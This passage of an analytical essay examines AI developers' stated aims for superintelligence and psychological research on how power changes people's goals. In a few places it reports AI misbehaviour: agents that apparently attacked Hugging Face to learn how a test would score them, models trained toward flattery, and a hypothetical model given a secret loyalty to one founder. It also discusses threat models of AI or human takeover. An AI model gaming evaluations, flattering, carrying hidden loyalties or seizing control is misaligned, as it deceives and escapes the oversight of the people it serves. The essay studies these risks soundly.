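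He is less exact about politics. He sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself, so he proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply of chips, keep chips from adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would then offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in exchange for their support. If this worked, it might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union had collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

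This is a real end state, which few of Amodei's competitors offer. But its rule for distributing benefits fits awkwardly with the rest of the essay. Amodei says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI did little for the developing world, yet some of the benefits are a reward for backing the coalition. He probably thinks a poor country that stayed neutral should get the malaria vaccine, but the essay doesn't settle it. As for who decides, he relies on close cooperation between companies and democratic governments, and on "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to reward and when to threaten.

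Arena Magazine called the essay one of the most sophisticated and concrete accounts of AI going well, but complained that it left questions unanswered. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection to Amodei's picture that a "country of geniuses" would very quickly build something better than itself, so plans for years in which it is the most advanced AI may never apply.

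In the 2024 essay, the people who might abuse AI are mostly autocrats. *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, adds people who, like Amodei, run AI companies. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic's CEO just warned everyone that the next big AI risk* quotes him as finding it "somewhat awkward" to say this as the head of one. In a passage Axios quotes, he warns that AI companies could use their products to brainwash their enormous numbers of users, and he asks for a lot of scrutiny of how the companies are governed.

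In a passage of the essay quoted by the blogger cyanbane, Amodei also recalls that Rockefeller and Carnegie felt a strong obligation to society, and argues that those leading the AI boom should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power". Any charity could accept the wealth, but Amodei doesn't say in that passage who should receive power over a superintelligence. A month later, he said on a podcast that he was at least somewhat uncomfortable with how much power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Fortune, 2026).

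### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The heads of the other large developers have given shorter answers. Hassabis has long described his plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. He has also called for an international research centre for AGI, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, with a separate body to inspect dangerous projects. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta wanted to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, so that people could pursue their own goals. He said rivals instead wanted to automate all valuable work centrally and have people live on the proceeds. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so one person would in effect decide how widely to share the technology. Musk founded xAI in 2023 to understand the true nature of the universe, an aim that gives little guidance on who should govern.

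| Source | Benefits promised | Who shares | Who decides | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' emails, 2017 (OpenAI) | A good future | Not settled | Musk: a board of up to 16. Brockman: eventually a government | No AGI dictatorship |
| Charter, 2018 (OpenAI) | Broad benefits, unspecified | All of humanity | OpenAI, with a duty to humanity | None beyond broad benefit |
| *Governance of superintelligence*, 2023 (OpenAI) | Growth and a better quality of life | Not specified | International inspectors, and the public by an undesigned method | A much more prosperous world |
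| Altman, and Altman and Pachocki, 2026 | Prosperity and faster science | Everyone, through a personal AGI | Democratic processes, and an international body able to slow development | Widely distributed power |
| Amodei, 2024 | Cures, and 20% growth in poor countries | Poor countries too, with extra benefits for the coalition's supporters | A coalition of democracies | An "eternal 1991" |
| Amodei on AI companies, 2026 | Not the subject | AI's leaders give away wealth and power | Companies, under outside scrutiny | Not the subject |
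| Hassabis | Solutions to "everything else" | Not specified | An international project with inspectors | Not specified |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | Help with personal goals | Everyone | Users for themselves, Meta for the rest | People directing their own AI |
| Musk, for xAI, 2023 | Understanding the universe | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

Several developers describe a better world, and most say that everyone should share in it. Musk's board is the only arrangement in the column on who decides that somebody could have put into practice within a week.

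### Six months alone with superintelligence

A hard case can test how definite these aims are. Suppose a company has superintelligence, no rival will have it for six months, and the company's own government demands it. The company can hand it over, refuse, give everyone access, or look for somebody else to take charge. Its employees should be able to work out from its stated aims which it will do.

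Employees could not settle from OpenAI's Charter whether to hand the system to a president, because handing it over and keeping it might both unduly concentrate power. The Charter's duty to humanity doesn't help much, because an elected government will say that it represents at least some of humanity, while the company represents its shareholders. Brockman's plan of July 2017 would support handing it over, since the last stage was a government project, but the letter he signed with Sutskever two months later would support refusing if the president looked likely to become a dictator.

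The 2023 statement gives a clearer answer: an international authority should be in charge. But none exists with the necessary powers. The International Atomic Energy Agency was established in July 1957, more than three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953. If an authority for AI took as long to set up, a company with a six-month lead would lose it long before the authority existed.

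Altman's texts of 2026 could justify any of the choices. He and Pachocki don't want governments to hold concentrated power, which is a reason for the company to refuse a government's demands. But Altman also wants democratic processes to settle the key decisions, and an elected government will claim to represent such a process, so the company could have reason to obey. The promise of a personal AGI is a reason to release the system to everyone. However, he accepts that highly capable models could make it easier to create a pathogen, and that OpenAI may sometimes have to trade some empowerment for more resilience, so perhaps it should release nothing.

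Amodei's entente strategy comes closest to predicting what a developer would do. Under it, a company should work with a democratic government, because democracies need the lead in AI. His conduct in the Claude dispute suggests that he would supply the government for nearly all uses, while refusing two and going to court over them. That approach suits a contract for a tool, but forbidding two uses would achieve very little if the government demanded the model itself and the means to retrain it. His 2024 essay also gives no test for when an elected government has become too dangerous to help.

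Sixteen people would have voted on how to answer the demand under the board Musk proposed in 2017. Nobody could have predicted their vote, and the government would hardly have felt bound by it.

### Evasion or modesty

This vagueness is convenient for a company, because a promise to benefit humanity meets little objection and any precise plan for the world would offend some government, investor or large group of customers. In his message of January 2018, when OpenAI was competing with Google for staff and money, Brockman called the moral high ground the company's "biggest tool". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, reads even Amodei's warnings as partly marketing, since Anthropic sells itself on safety.

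AI developers' lack of a detailed plan for such power can be read much more charitably. Nobody elected these people, and a chief executive who published a detailed constitution for the world would be more alarming than one who admitted he didn't have one. Developers who think the public should choose the future have a good reason not to decide it beforehand. Amodei writes that it is dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world, and that he is put off by leaders who talk like prophets.

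But modesty is a much better excuse for being vague about outcomes than about procedure. A developer that knows it has no mandate should be especially keen to say who does, and what it will do if they ask for its technology. Instead, developers are fairly specific about cures and growth but vague about who would make the final decisions. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders said they would experiment with ways for the public to decide. Three years later Altman and Pachocki still had not named an institution to put in charge, although the company they were running had become far more powerful.

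A company can't create an international agency on its own, and picking its own overseer would invite suspicion. It could still publish what it would do in the meantime, such as whom it would tell within a day of realising how far ahead it was.

Sutskever and Brockman's confession suggests that the two explanations are more compatible than they look. They had not thought about what success would mean because thinking about it felt arrogant. This seems more believable than a plot to conceal their aims, since they were writing privately and criticising themselves. But it is not very comforting, because people who are too modest to plan for great power may still get it, and would then have to decide quickly how to use it.

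### Whether money or power changed the aims

In its tax filings for 2016 and 2017, OpenAI described its goal as advancing AI for humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with benefits spread as widely and evenly as possible. Fortune (2026) traced the wording through every later filing and quotes the scholar Alnoor Ebrahim, who objects that the current mission does not explicitly mention safety. He says this will make it hard to hold the boards accountable for safety.

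Commercial need explains OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit structure better than growing power does, because the move began when OpenAI had almost no power over anyone. In July 2017 it had 55 employees and was proud of a program that had just beaten its best test player at a video game. But its founders had just concluded that AI research would cost them billions of dollars, and within weeks they began discussing a for-profit company. When OpenAI later argued for changing its structure again, it said that serving all of humanity required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

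Commercial need also helps to explain why Altman's 2026 principles for OpenAI leave out the promise to stop competing. The Charter still contains that promise, and an October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires OpenAI to keep publishing the document. But in the 2026 principles Altman wrote only that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" before going further. He did not specify what would trigger this collaboration or mention stopping work on OpenAI's own system to help a rival. Investors who have put in tens of billions of dollars would presumably prefer the new wording.

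Even OpenAI's promise to share AI with everyone suits a company that sells subscriptions. OpenAI has given up little for it so far, though the promise may still be sincere. The proposal for an international body that could slow development is better evidence of what Altman wants, because OpenAI could lose a great deal from it, although the body would also restrain competitors.

As their companies have grown more powerful, AI leaders seem to have changed what they talk about more than what they say they would do with power. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found that Altman's principles contain less about AGI and more about power than OpenAI's Charter. TechRadar also noticed that AGI had nearly vanished from the principles, but it was back within six weeks as something to give everyone on Earth. Amodei likewise began to stress the danger from AI companies once his own was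 among the most powerful. Neither man has publicly claimed more authority for himself as his company has grown.

The 2017 emails contain the one case that money doesn't explain well. Musk told his co-founders that he didn't want to control AGI but, as they saw it, he then insisted on absolute control of the company that was supposed to build it. He could have demanded less and still funded the company. OpenAI had almost no power at the time, so if power influenced his terms, it was power he only expected to have.

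## How gaining power could change what people want

Sutskever and Brockman thought the negotiations of 2017 had shown what Musk really wanted, but the same emails allow other readings. The prospect of controlling AGI may have changed what he wanted, or forced him to decide something he had never had to think about. Or he may have had no particular plan for AGI and just not wanted anyone else in charge of it. The emails can't settle this, but each reading is an instance of a more general hypothesis about what power does to people's aims:

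- Power makes vague aims clearer, because the holder has to decide matters that circumstances used to settle.
- Power reveals aims that the holder already had but could not afford to act on.
- Power changes aims, so that the holder comes to want things he would once have rejected.
- Aims stay vague, and the holder mainly protects his position.

The idea that power changes people's aims has the most explicit argument behind it. In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) starts from the observation that most people have both generous and selfish desires. Society rewards decent behaviour and punishes bad behaviour, and because others can partly see through a pretence, becoming decent is often easier than faking it. Someone with enough power no longer depends on those rewards, and the people around them stop bringing them bad news, so their worse desires can grow. Cotton-Barratt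 says he reached this view by thinking it through and questioning language models about well-known theories, so it summarises existing ideas and adds no new evidence.

Part of the case that power reveals desires people already had comes from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether people with superintelligence would come to agree about what is good. People today have practical reasons to keep their stated morals close to everyone else's, since odd views invite disapproval and make it harder to cooperate. A ruler without those reasons might act on views he had kept to himself. But one of the essay's examples shows that pressure can also change what people actually believe. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Few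 of them would turn out to secretly want it if the pressure ended.

The other two hypotheses are inferred from arguments about related questions. Forethought points out that people with very different values agree on health, wealth and autonomy because these help with almost any goal. Once people have as much of them as they can use, they have to decide what to use them for. AI developers mostly promise goods of this kind, so once cures and money are abundant, developers might have to settle the questions they now leave open.

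The idea that a ruler would mainly protect his position draws on *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Such power has the highest possible expected utility for any agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can be sure of getting the outcome it likes best, and no gamble is worth more than that. This is true even if the agent doesn't yet know which outcome it likes best. But the paper is about AI agents, and people are much less consistent than expected utility maximisers. According to the paper, power is also less tempting to an agent that would do well without it or would risk a lot by seeking it. This may apply to the head of an AI company, who is already rich.

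A ruler who isn't sure what he wants also has a reason to wait. Suppose he has two plans, thinks each is equally likely to be the right one, and would learn which is right by waiting a year. The right plan is worth 100 to him and the wrong one nothing. Acting now is worth 50 on average, so he will wait unless he would lose more than 50 by delaying. If there is always more to learn, he can repeat this reasoning every year and never decide.

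| Hypothesis | What to expect after someone gains power | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Aims become clearer | Specific plans on matters that his earlier private papers never mention | Reconstructed from Forethought |
| Aims come into the open | Quick action on plans that his private papers already contain | Partly argued by Forethought |
| Aims change | Slow drift away from what he once wrote, even in private | Argued by Cotton-Barratt |
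| Aims stay vague | Heavy spending on security, few irreversible decisions, and more general talk | Reconstructed from *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* |

The hypotheses can all be true of one person at different times. Private papers from before the person had power would help to tell the hypotheses apart, which is why the OpenAI emails are useful. Experiments and biographies are mainly evidence about whether power changes people.

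A clearer aim is not necessarily a better one. Most people would be safer under a ruler who vaguely hopes they will be happy than under one who knows exactly which religion everybody must practise. But a ruler with no plan can still do great harm to anyone who threatens his position. There is good reason to want AI developers to be more definite about their aims, because outsiders can then judge those aims, but the aims won't necessarily improve as a result.

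### Two founders who agree for now

Two hypothetical founders of an AI company, Mira and Paul, have to choose between releasing a model and delaying it. Both prefer to release it. Mira wants customers to have the benefits, while Paul wants the revenue he needs to build superintelligence. They vote the same way at every meeting, so their colleagues can't tell from the votes that their motives differ.

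Now suppose the company gets far enough ahead to overpower a government. Three choices that used to be idle speculation become possible:

| | Ranking today | Ranking once the company has the power |
|---|---|---|
| Mira | Release, delay | Share control, keep control for now, impose my plan |
| Paul | Release, delay | Impose my plan, keep control for now, share control |

There are 120 ways to rank the five options (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Sixty of these put release above delay, and among those sixty, each of the six possible rankings of the three new options occurs ten times. If an observer starts out thinking all 120 rankings are equally likely and then sees a founder choose release, the observer learns nothing about what that founder would do with power over a government.

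In practice, releasing a model is probably connected to wanting to share control. Suppose that 90% of founders who want to share control would release the model, as would 80% of founders who want to impose a plan. If an observer thinks both types are equally common, a release should lead them to put the chance that the founder wants to share control at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. An act that reduces the founder's future control is much better evidence. If 60% of sharers but only 10% of imposers would give outsiders a binding vote on the board, a founder who does so has a 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%, chance of being a sharer. Even this is evidence only of what the founder wants at the time, which is one reason for rivals to distrust promises from someone whose aims may change.

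If power reveals aims, Mira and Paul had these rankings all along. If it makes aims clearer, neither had thought about the three new options until they came up. If it changes aims, Mira may start with her own ranking and end up with Paul's.

Outsiders might not be able to tell what the founders want even after the company has the power. "Keep control for now" is both founders' second choice, so it is the obvious compromise. An undecided founder would choose it too. A founder who wants to share power, one who wants to impose their own aims and one who is undecided could therefore all behave the same way for years, until an event such as an election or a founder's illness forced a decision.

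Forethought compares moral reflection to walking. Two people who start in the same place and each walk 10 metres can't end up more than 20 metres apart. If they each walk 100 miles, headings that differ by one degree put them about 1.7 miles apart, and headings at a right angle put them 141 miles apart. People have done little moral reflection so far, and they have lacked the technology to act fully on their conclusions. Today, someone who believes a good life consists of pleasure and someone who believes it consists of getting what one wants both support curing diseases. With enough technology, the first might aim for a nearly uniform state of bliss in which people have hardly any wishes left, which the second would consider a disaster.

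### Who would be willing to seize power

Mira and Paul are imaginary founders, but the people most likely to gain power over a state are not a random sample of humanity. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note, Davidson (2025) stresses that people vary enormously in how kind they are, and that those willing to take over are more likely to have the "dark triad" traits of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others).

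Even rare traits can become common among people who seize power. Suppose that 2% of those with the opportunity are ruthless, and that a ruthless person is ten times as likely as anyone else to take it. Ruthless people would then make up about 17% of those who seize power. If they were fifty times as likely to take it, they would make up about half. The selection is weaker if the head of a company gets power without seizing it, because his model turned out better than everyone else's, though he would still have needed a good deal of ambition to become head of the company.

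Davidson mainly asks whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to take over the world. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) presents the two risks as a dilemma. An AGI that doesn't share human goals may disempower everyone, while one that does gives the people who control it far more power than any existing technology could. As developers get better at making AI obey, the outcome depends more on the aims of the people it obeys.

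Davidson expects AI systems to be better on average than people by human moral standards. Evolution rewarded selfishness whenever people could get away with it, whereas developers can choose what to reward and can monitor a model far more closely than any society monitors its members. But he is much less certain about what aims AI systems will have, so the ones that take over could still be worse than the humans who would. Suppose the goodness of human aims follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while the goodness of AI aims follows one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. If only those scoring below −2 would take over, the humans who did so would average about −2.4 and the AI systems about −3.6.

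Davidson draws a similar graph but argues that a simple cutoff of this kind is not quite right, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much he respects the law and other people's freedom, and only partly on his long-run aims. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the system accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values. Similarly, selection among people favours readiness to break rules, so it would favour both the vengeful and idealists who are sure their plans would help everyone, and Paul could be either.

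Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, partly because a human might act out of sadism or revenge and would make more stupid mistakes. But he also gives a strong reason for doubt. AI companies increasingly train models on automated tasks that reward getting things done, and a system driven mostly by that might use the future for something almost worthless to people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how a test would score them, were closer to the systems Davidson worries about than to the kindly models he knew in early 2025.

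### Whether a secure ruler would be kind

Davidson notes that many ruthless people are ruthless because it helps them get ahead. Someone who already leads the world and has highly advanced technology gains little by mistreating others, so he might behave better after securing power than he did while pursuing it. In that case, his earlier ruthlessness would be a poor guide to what he ultimately wanted.

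The case for expecting a benign ruler starts from the premise that most people wish others more good than harm. Rulers have usually mistreated their subjects to get wealth out of them or to avoid being overthrown, and have caused many other deaths through incompetence. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would not need his subjects' labour, would have no rivals to fear and could ask it for the likely results of any policy. He could also be generous while giving up very little of his wealth. If he gave the public 1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, they would share ten times what the whole world now produces. Forethought was surprised by how many people who read drafts of its essay thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a future close to the best one possible.

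Economics gives this optimism some support. People get less and less out of each extra dollar they spend on themselves, but helping a second million people does about as much good as helping the first million. Suppose a ruler spends c on himself and g on others, both in billions of dollars, and wants to make

ln(c) + g

as large as possible. An extra billion spent on himself adds about 1/c, while an extra billion spent on others always adds 1, so he stops spending on himself at c = 1. With two billion dollars he would give away half, and with a trillion he would give away 99.9%. The weight he puts on other people can be very small, because enough wealth will eventually make it decisive.

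But other wishes can also grow without limit. Forethought mentions a desire to own ever more galaxies or to see ever more shrines to oneself. Let s be the ruler's spending on shrines, and add 1.01s to the formula. An extra billion spent on shrines would then always be worth 1% more to him than an extra billion spent on other people, so he would give other people nothing. A founder with only a few billion dollars might hardly notice which of the two wishes was stronger, but the difference would decide what happened to nearly everything he later controlled.

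The behaviour of today's rich is not encouraging either. Forethought puts the total wealth of billionaires at around $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away only about $50 billion a year, or around 6% of that income. This suggests that becoming very rich doesn't by itself make people spend most of their income on others. It is weak evidence about absolute rulers, since billionaires still compete with one another and can still lose their money.

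Security can improve a ruler only if he feels secure, and he may go on looking for hidden rivals all his life, especially if he took power by surprise himself. If he doesn't need his subjects, he has no practical reason to exploit them, but he also has no practical reason to keep them around.

The optimists think people are naturally decent and competition makes them worse, so a ruler without competitors should improve. Cotton-Barratt thinks people are decent largely because they depend on one another, which suggests that a ruler who no longer depends on anybody should get worse. Cotton-Barratt grants that a ruler with absolute power would at least no longer need to do unethical things to gain more. The optimistic case seems fairly plausible for food, housing and medicine, which would cost the ruler almost nothing. It is much weaker for anything people would want a say in, because letting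 them decide would mean giving up some control.

### Reflection, and advisers that test or flatter

Optimists also expect a ruler to reflect. Forethought thinks superintelligence could let one person run billions of simulations of what he would conclude after millions of years of thought, using different starting points and ways of thinking. It also expects AI to become better at moral reasoning than any human and to clear up disagreements that rest on factual errors.

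A ruler could still disregard the results of moral reflection. In Forethought's example, someone buying a partner's birthday present might suspect that after countless years of moral reflection they would think the money should go to strangers, but they would probably buy the present anyway. A ruler might also find his more reflective self alien and unpleasant, or fail to follow its reasoning, much as a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC would have struggled to see why online privacy matters. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the longer essay, adds that people might avoid any reflection that threatens their identity, ideology or self-interest.

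Even people who reflected seriously might reach different conclusions. They would have to choose how much to trust their first intuitions, which arguments to count as persuasive and how far they were willing to move from their present values. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, nothing guarantees that two careful thinkers would make the same choices. If there are such facts, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't want to act on them.

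An AI adviser could fix one of the problems Cotton-Barratt describes. Human advisers keep bad news from powerful people because they fear for their careers. An AI system has no career to protect, so it could tell a ruler that two of his aims conflict, or that his plan depends on something false. Davidson thinks a human who followed AI advice could avoid blunders as well as an AI ruler would.

The ruler would choose the AI adviser, though. Forethought observes that politicians pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to act on it but seldom whether it is wrong. Developers train models partly on people's approval of their answers, which already encourages the models to tell users what they like to hear. A ruler who controlled the training could order more flattery, or produce it by accident by rewarding the answers he enjoyed.

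Both kinds of adviser would make his aims clearer. One that tested his views might turn a vague hope for human happiness into a workable plan, or persuade him to drop a bad idea. But if the adviser flattered him, it might turn his resentment into a detailed list of enemies, with good arguments for punishing them. Feeling more certain after talking to his adviser would therefore be weak evidence that he was right. He could learn more by consulting advisers that other people had trained for different purposes, and by taking it seriously when they agreed that he was wrong.

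Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, would go further and give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems whose values change as they reflect, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested. A flattered ruler would then do less damage because he would make fewer decisions. But somebody has to judge when the systems have passed their tests, and a ruler who dislikes how their values are changing could keep delaying the handoff by saying they need more testing.

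### Three people with clear aims

If a small group holds the power, its members may have to be more explicit about their aims than a single ruler, who can leave his vague even to himself. Partners who don't fully trust one another will want to know what they are agreeing to. Musk's plan for a board of 16 came out of this kind of bargaining.

Clear individual aims don't always give the group a clear aim, however. Suppose three people control a superintelligence and must choose between sharing control (x), keeping it for now (y) and imposing a plan they have drafted together (z). They rank the options like this:

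| Member | First | Second | Third | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | y | z | Nobody should impose a plan on the world |
| B | y | z | x | Waiting is safest, and sharing control is the hardest step to undo |
| C | z | x | y | Almost any decision is better than drifting |

A and C prefer sharing to waiting, A and B prefer waiting to the plan, and B and C prefer the plan to sharing. Whatever the group chooses, two of the three members would prefer something else. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet described this problem, which can arise even when no one is confused or dishonest.

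The person who sets the order of votes can then decide the result, because the option that enters last wins if everyone votes honestly. If the group votes on x against y and then puts the winner against z, it ends up with z. If it starts with y against z, it ends up with x, and if it starts with x against z, it ends up with y. Members also have a reason to hide their preferences. In the vote that starts with x against y, A would get z, her worst outcome, by voting honestly. If she votes for y at the start instead, y wins both rounds and she gets her second choice. An outsider reading the minutes would wrongly conclude that A prefers waiting to sharing.

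Such cycles are not very common. Three people can rank three options in 216 (6 × 6 × 6) combinations, and 12 of these produce a cycle, so the chance of a cycle is about 5.6% if all combinations are equally likely. But real groups don't have random preferences, and a group with absolute power would choose among far more than three options.

Trade can resolve some of these disagreements. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary ideas of a good life get the Milky Way, while a minority that wants as much total happiness as possible gets all the other galaxies humanity can reach. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade works less well between people who care about the same thing but disagree about it, such as two believers who worship different gods. It also does little for A, B and C, because they disagree about control itself, which they cannot both share and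 keep.

A group in this position may find it easier to agree on a procedure than on an outcome. Each member can accept a rotating chair or a unanimity rule while still hoping to win later. Such agreement is easiest while nobody can predict what the procedure will produce. Once members can see how the order of votes affects the outcome, they will disagree about the order just as they disagreed about the options. Forethought warns that the choice of procedure can change the result a great deal. Under majority rule, for instance, a majority could ban something that a minority values highly and the majority cares little about. A smaller group is less likely to include anyone who will speak for that minority.

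A deadlocked group may also come under the control of one member. If it can't agree to share control or to impose a plan, it keeps control by default, and the person who manages the system day to day makes more and more of the decisions. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that if several people have access to an AGI, any one of them could try to use it to dominate everyone else, including the rest of the group. If C runs the training while the three argue, she can give the next model a secret loyalty to her, and A and B may not notice until they can no longer overrule her.

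## What experiments and studies of leaders show about power and aims

Psychologists study how power affects people mostly by giving students a little power for an hour, or by asking them to recall a time when they had power. The researchers usually also choose the goal, such as winning points or finishing a task, so their experiments show much more about how people with power pursue a goal than about what they ultimately want.

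Many of the experiments test a theory by Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003). They propose that powerful people have more rewards around them and more freedom to pursue them, so they feel better, pay more attention to rewards, think more automatically and hold back less. People without power face more threats and constraints, which makes them anxious, watchful and careful. Psychologists call the first state approach and the second inhibition. The theory predicts that power makes people act, but not whether they will act well, because a generous person who stops holding back gives more and a greedy one takes more.

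### Pursuing a goal and knowing what one wants

Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003), in *From Power to Action*, ran three experiments on whether power makes people act. In the first, they told 32 people that some would manage the others in building a Lego model. Before the building was due to start, everyone played one hand of blackjack on a computer. Taking another card would improve their odds, but most professionals don't dare to take one in that position. Of the managers, 92% took the card, compared with 58% of the subordinates and 59% of a later group with no role.

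In the second experiment, 66 students each wrote about a time when they had power over somebody or when somebody had power over them. They then sat at a desk with a fan blowing in their faces, without being told whether they could touch it. Of those who wrote about having power, 69% moved the fan or switched it off, compared with 42% of the others.

The third experiment used the same writing task with 155 business students, and a control group wrote about the previous day. Some students could then take up to ten points from a common pool, while others could contribute up to ten of their own. Among those who could contribute, students who had remembered having power gave 5.4 points on average, against 4.1 in the control group. Among those who could take, the averages were 7.2 and 6.7, but that difference was not statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore gave better evidence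 that power makes people generous than that it makes them greedy.

These results are fragile. The first would have missed the usual threshold for statistical significance if one more manager had refused the card, and the second would have missed it if one more student who remembered having power had put up with the fan.

Guinote (2007), in *Power and goal pursuit*, studied several phases of pursuing a goal, from setting it to taking opportunities to reach it. She argues that powerful people get what they want more easily partly because they are better at acting in line with their goals. *Getting what you want* (2010) found that ideas related to a goal came to mind more readily for participants with power while they worked towards it, and that this faded as soon as they reached it. Participants without power were less focused during the task and kept thinking about the goal afterwards.

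This makes it plausible that the head of an AI company who gained more power would pursue his current goals harder. But people can pursue a goal effectively without knowing what they ultimately want. A chief executive can be extremely focused on building superintelligence before his rivals do and still have no idea what he would use it for. No one in these experiments had to decide what they ultimately wanted.

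Power might also make people less likely to ask such questions. Galinsky and his co-authors cite studies of the US Supreme Court in which justices in unanimous groups reasoned about policy in less complex ways than justices whose majority faced vocal dissent. This is weak evidence, because unanimous cases may be easier, but it fits the worry that someone whom nobody contradicts will stop examining his own views.

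Two experiments seemed to show that power can also make undecided people wait, as the hypothesis that aims stay vague would predict. Students read about an employee and had to decide whether to promote or fire him. When the information was mixed, students who had written about having power were more inclined to delay the decision (6.3 on a scale from 0 to 10) than those who had written about lacking it (5.2). FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat the finding, which failed.

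### Whether power brings out what is already there

In an experiment by Chen, Lee-Chai and Bargh (2001), students sat in a professor's office, either in the large chair behind the desk or in the guest's chair. They chose which of ten exercises to do themselves and left the rest for another student, who was supposedly late. In the professor's chair, students who generally felt responsible for other people's needs took on more of the work, while those who thought of relationships more as an exchange of favours left more of it to the other student.

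DeCelles and colleagues (2012) measured moral identity, or how important being a moral person is to someone's self-image. In their experiment, 102 students wrote about either having power or an ordinary day, then took between zero and ten points from a shared pool. After writing about an ordinary day, students took about 6.5 points whether their moral identity was strong or weak. After writing about power, those with a strong moral identity took about 5.5 and those with a weak one about 7.5. This is consistent with the idea that power brings out existing differences between people.

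Galinsky et al. (2008) reported five experiments in which thinking about power made people less open to influence from their surroundings. For example, they conformed less to other people's opinions, and in a negotiation they relied more on their own general attitude to cooperation and less on their opponent's reputation.

If power brings out what is already in people, it should make some more helpful and others less so, with little effect on average. In *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, Zhu, He and Sun (2024) combined studies of how a temporary sense of power, which they call "state power", affects helping. In one of their models, which covered 105 results, the estimated average effect was −0.09 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.28 to 0.10. But the underlying effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 0.68 (√(0.15 + 0.31)). If they follow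 a bell curve, power increased helping in about 45% of cases and reduced it in the rest.

The participants' average age and the share of women did not explain this variation. Differences in character or differences between the tasks might explain it. *Cheating at the top* (Kim and Guinote, 2022) gives some support to character, as it found that a dominant personality explains dishonesty more consistently than power does.

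### Whether power changes people

*Interpersonal Power* (Sturm and Antonakis, 2015), a review of the research, finds evidence both that power can profoundly change people and that it frees them to express themselves. Kipnis (1972) ran one of the first experiments on how power changes people. He had 28 students manage a group of fictitious workers. Half of the students could raise or cut pay, transfer workers and fire them, while the other half could only try to persuade them. All the students saw the same output from the workers. Those with the extra powers tried to influence the workers more often, had a lower opinion of the workers' output, attributed the workers' efforts to their own control, and were less interested in meeting them.

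The experiment had only 28 students, but it suggests how power could change someone's aims indirectly. A manager who believes that people work only because he makes them has a reason to keep controlling them, even if he started out wanting them to be free.

The best experiments on change are in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015), because they gave people real power over real money. In the first, the researchers picked 162 leaders at random from 478 business students in Switzerland. Each leader chose how to pay himself and his followers, who were in the same room but didn't know who he was. A selfish choice gave the leader five extra points for every six that his followers lost. With one follower and three options, the chance of a selfish choice was 39%. It rose to 61% when the leader had three followers, to 59% when he had one follower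 but a fourth, even more selfish option, and to 78% when he had three followers and all four options.

The second study followed 168 leaders through three stages of five decisions each. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader would do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. They told everyone the result. In the second stage, 72 randomly chosen leaders got two more followers, and in the third they also got the very selfish option. The estimated chance that one of these leaders would choose selfishly all five times in a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. For the other leaders, it stayed around 14%.

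Most leaders who had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option chose it themselves at least once in the last two stages, including 81% of those with more power and 53% of those with less. What people say about power before they have it seems to be a poor predictor of what they will do, even when they have no reason to lie.

The researchers had measured honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks earlier. Leaders who scored higher tended to behave better at the start, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power. This counts against the idea that power only reveals differences in character. High testosterone seemed to make the effect stronger, but that finding is less certain because the researchers tested many other traits too. Both studies recruited participants from the same Swiss university, so they need repeating elsewhere.

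Even so, the second study doesn't prove that anyone's aims changed. Suppose a leader values her own points, minus half the average gap between herself and each follower:

| Stage | Option | Leader's points | Each follower's points | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Default | 100 | 70 | 85 |
| All | Equal split | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| First, with one follower | Selfish | 150 | 10 | 80 |
| Second and third, with three followers | Selfish | 150 | 50 | 100 |
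| Third, with three followers | Very selfish | 250 | 10 | 130 |

Suppose a leader cares about money and fairness in the same proportions throughout the experiment. She picks the equal split in the first stage, the selfish option in the second and the very selfish one in the third. An observer would say that power had corrupted her, although only her options have changed. With three followers, the selfish option costs each of them much less, and the very selfish option offers her far more than she could get before. Bendahan and colleagues kept the ratio of the leader's gain to the followers' total loss constant, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

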